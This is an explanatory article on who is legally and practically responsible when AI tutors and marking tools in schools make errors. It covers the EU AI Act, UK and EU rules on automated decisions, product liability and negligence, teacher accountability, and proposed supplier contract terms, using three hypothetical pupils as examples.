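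A supplier can't avoid the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems just by adding a teacher who approves the output. The Act exempts some tools that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. The European Commission's examples include a program that averages a pupil's grades and one that checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording. A supplier that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the product. But no exemption applies if the tool profiles people, which means evaluating them automatically from their personal data, as most marking and placement tools probably do.

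AI that checks human examiners is harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a tool that flags unusual grading by an instructor so that a person can investigate. But if the AI marks every script itself to find discrepancies, it is also evaluating pupils' work, so an exam board could not safely assume the exemption applies.

### What suppliers and schools must do

Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider", and the school or exam board that uses the system is the "deployer". Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep technical documentation, build in logging and give clear instructions. They must assess the system against the Act before selling it, then monitor it and report serious incidents.

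They must also design it so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the rule, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

A marking tool that showed Esther's examiner only "3 out of 12" and an "approve" button would hardly meet this standard. The examiner would need to see the essay and the reasons for the mark, know which kinds of answer the tool marks badly, and be able to change the result.

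According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, schools and exam boards must give the people responsible for this oversight the competence, training, authority and support they need. Schools and exam boards must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell pupils that AI plays a part in decisions about them. Public schools must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system. Esther could ask for an explanation of the AI's role in her result. These duties fall on the institution, not on the teacher personally.

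A school could accidentally take on the supplier's duties by using a general chatbot to put pupils in groups, a high-risk use the supplier never intended. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give the school technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt, however, if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One line in the terms of use could therefore leave a school with duties it cannot realistically meet, so schools should keep general chatbots out of placement and final grading.

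### Before December 2027

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The amendment moved their start date for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Some systems already on the market will have a further grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*.

Other parts of the Act already apply. It bans most systems that infer pupils' emotions, and suppliers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the delay does not affect this disclosure duty. Suppliers and schools must also help their staff understand AI, but since July they have not had to guarantee any particular level of understanding. None of these rules would have prevented the three errors.

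Even the full Act will not entitle the pupils to compensation. Authorities will be able to fine a supplier that breaks the high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the money will not go to Esther. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

English schools are outside the Act, but a British supplier that sells its tutor in Estonia has to comply because the Act covers suppliers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

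### Decisions by machine alone

Data protection law already covers Daniel and Esther. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent would be a weak basis for using a machine alone to mark a compulsory exam, because pupils can't freely refuse. An EU exam board that wanted machine-only marks would probably need a national law that allowed them.

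Britain had almost the same rule until 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Organisations may now let a machine alone make most of their significant decisions about people, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let that person comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the change removes the right to meaningful human involvement in such decisions.

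The new rule protects Esther mostly after she has received a wrong mark, and only if she invokes it. Ofqual, the exam regulator, still bans using AI as the sole marker, so on this point it now protects English pupils better than data protection law does.

Whether a mark counts as a decision by machine alone depends on whether a person was "meaningfully" involved. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that the person must have the training to understand the system, consider the relevant information and have the authority to change the outcome. They must do this for every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. Under this test, having a person check one essay in ten, as in Massachusetts, would leave nine out of ten marks as decisions by machine alone.

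Not every automated mark is a decision in this sense. The ICO excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, so marking against a multiple-choice answer key probably falls outside its rules, much as it does under Ofqual's. But the ICO lists awarding grades and personalised learning among the things that may affect people significantly, and warns that a decision with little effect on most people may have a large effect on a child.

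If Daniel's head of mathematics compared the recommendation with his classwork and was free to move him, she made the decision. If she clicked "accept all" for 180 pupils, the decision was automated and the school owed Daniel the four safeguards. A false rule about fractions is probably not a decision about Amina, in which case she has no claim to those safeguards.

The American privacy group EPIC criticises the British rules as too narrow, because a decision can fall outside them if a person merely acts on a machine's conclusion. The ICO's work on recruitment suggests this is a real problem. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that the ICO found many organisations claimed to have human review, but the review was "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied". Applicants did not know that a machine had in effect made the decision.

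In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders drew heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a placement score that schools nearly always followed could count as the decision, even if a teacher signed the form. British courts don't have to follow this ruling.

The British rules may soon become clearer. The ICO has to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and courts must take that code into account (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). In August it was still preparing the code and planning research on how AI affects children (Figueiredo, *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox*, 2026). The government has also committed to a separate code for educational technology (5Rights Foundation, *New UK data law*). Ministers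 can redefine meaningful human involvement by regulation, so they could decide, without a new Act, that a read-behind is enough.

### Compensation for lost learning

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to incorporate the new Product Liability Directive into national law, according to the law firm Covington (2025). The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, even if they were not careless. At first sight, an AI tutor that teaches false mathematics seems to be a defective product.

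But the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage. The European Parliament lists death, property damage and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Destroyed or corrupted data also counts. A false rule, a year in the wrong group and a failed qualification are not on the list. Purely financial loss doesn't count either, so Esther could not use the directive to claim wages from a job she missed. The family of a child who harmed herself after an AI tutor encouraged her might have a claim. The supplier could not exclude this liability by contract, as Reed Smith notes. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December.

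The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* leaves open claims under national law, so pupils may still have a claim for breach of contract or negligence, for example. Britain has not adopted the directive, but its Law Commission is consulting on similar reforms, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform*.

Courts disagree about whether poor education can be grounds for a negligence claim. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held an education authority liable because its psychologist carelessly failed to recognise a pupil's dyslexia. In *Peter W.* (1976), a California court rejected a claim by a young man who left high school reading like a ten-year-old, partly because it found no agreed standard of good teaching to apply.

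Even in England, Daniel would have to prove that a reasonably careful school would have noticed the mistake, and that he would have learned more in a higher group. Amina's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. Both would benefit more from a school that quickly finds and corrects the error than from a right to sue. If a teacher was careless, the employer would normally pay any damages, though the teacher could still be disciplined.

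The table shows roughly what each party owes the three pupils. Some of these duties are legal and others are matters of good practice:

| Error | Supplier | School or exam board | Teacher or examiner | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina's false rule | Correct the tutor and warn schools; few specific duties under the AI Act | Choose and supervise the tool with reasonable care | Reteach the rule once the mistake comes to light | If it approved or bought the tutor, check it and act on reports |
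| Daniel's group | In the EU, the high-risk duties from December 2027 | Give the person who decides enough training and authority; reconsider the placement if the family objects | Compare the recommendation with his work, and override it if necessary | Investigate complaints about the product or the use of data |
| Esther's mark | The same high-risk duties | Explain the result, offer a human review and look for other affected pupils | Judge the work independently of the AI's mark | Enforce the marking rules and require a wider re-mark if needed |

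### The accountable teacher

Guidance for schools often simply holds the teacher responsible. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, which covers qualifications that schools and colleges mark themselves, tells assessors that they "remain fully accountable" for marks and feedback even if they use AI. They must review every submission in full and check the AI's output for factual mistakes, bias and fit with the criteria. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, from another English awarding organisation, applies the same rule. Colleges don't need permission to use AI, but they must tell NCFE if they do.

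There is a good case for this. Esther could go to a named professional who had read her essay, could explain the mark and had the authority to reject the machine's suggestion. If five organisations shared the responsibility, each could send her to the next. Assessors who know they will have to defend a mark also have a reason to check it. Teachers already have this kind of responsibility, since they have to correct a faulty worksheet in class even if it came from a textbook.

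The strongest argument against it comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation usually handled. Much of the blame fell on the pilots.

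Daniel's head of mathematics could end up in the same position. If she had one afternoon to approve 180 placements and the tool gave no reasons, her approval would do little to protect pupils but would make her the obvious person to blame. Hers would be the only name on the decision, even if the supplier knew that the test underrates pupils who read slowly and the school had set the deadline.

City & Guilds avoids part of this problem because an assessor can read an essay and compare it with the mark scheme. It also requires colleges to train assessors and tell them what to do when they disagree with the AI. But it sets no minimum time for the review, although it admits that reading everything may reduce the time saved. If an essay takes 14 minutes to read and judge and another six to write feedback on, AI can help mainly with the feedback. An assessor who needs two minutes to check the AI's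 draft saves four of the 20 minutes, or 20%. A college that expects AI to halve marking time is therefore asking assessors to skip some of the reading they are accountable for.

NCFE lets teachers take the risk of using AI to mark work, but its own examiners do not yet use AI to mark external assessments. NCFE is still testing possible uses.

Holding teachers fully accountable makes much less sense for AI tutors. No teacher can read 600 replies in a lesson, so making Amina's teacher answerable for each one would not have prevented the false rule. It would be fairer to hold teachers responsible for output they had the time and information to check, and for acting on faults they know about. The supplier should answer for the tutor's other replies, and the school for the deadlines and training it gave its staff. The EU's oversight rules follow this principle more closely than the English guidance,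 because they require suppliers and schools to make the overseer's job possible.

### Terms that share the burden

A contract can assign these responsibilities before anything goes wrong. City & Guilds already requires colleges to have a service-level agreement for outside marking software, but such agreements often deal mainly with how reliably the software runs and how quickly the supplier answers calls. An agreement that also covered wrong content and wrong marks could include these terms:

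| Term | What the supplier agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Known weaknesses | Disclose the topics, languages and groups of pupils for which the product does worse |
| Changes | Give notice before changing the model, and let the school switch the product off until someone has tested the new version |
| Evidence | Keep the records needed to trace a fault and hand them over within a fixed time |
| Correction | Fix a confirmed fault by a deadline and identify every pupil affected |
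| Remedy | Pay for re-marking, a new placement test or extra lessons |
| Teacher's role | Accept responsibility for faults that a teacher could not reasonably have seen |

The amended AI Act offers a model for the first and third terms. When a school or company takes over responsibility for a high-risk system, the original supplier normally has to disclose known failures and provide documentation. The Act also requires the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the company whose model it uses, covering the information and technical access the supplier needs. Schools could ask for similar promises about ordinary AI tutors, which the Act mostly doesn't regulate. In England, a contract could also make the government's voluntary product standards binding.

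The remedy should help the pupils. Esther did not sign the contract, so she may have no right to enforce it, though English law allows the parties to give her that right. A refund of the college's subscription would not help her, but a promise to pay for a re-mark within ten days might save her place on a course.

Suppliers won't accept unlimited liability, and small ones could not survive it. A cap based on the likely cost of putting errors right would be more realistic. If re-marking costs £5 a script and a fault could affect 20,000 scripts, the cap should be at least £100,000, however little the college pays for the software. A ministry or a group of schools would usually have to negotiate this, as with Estonia's national contract.
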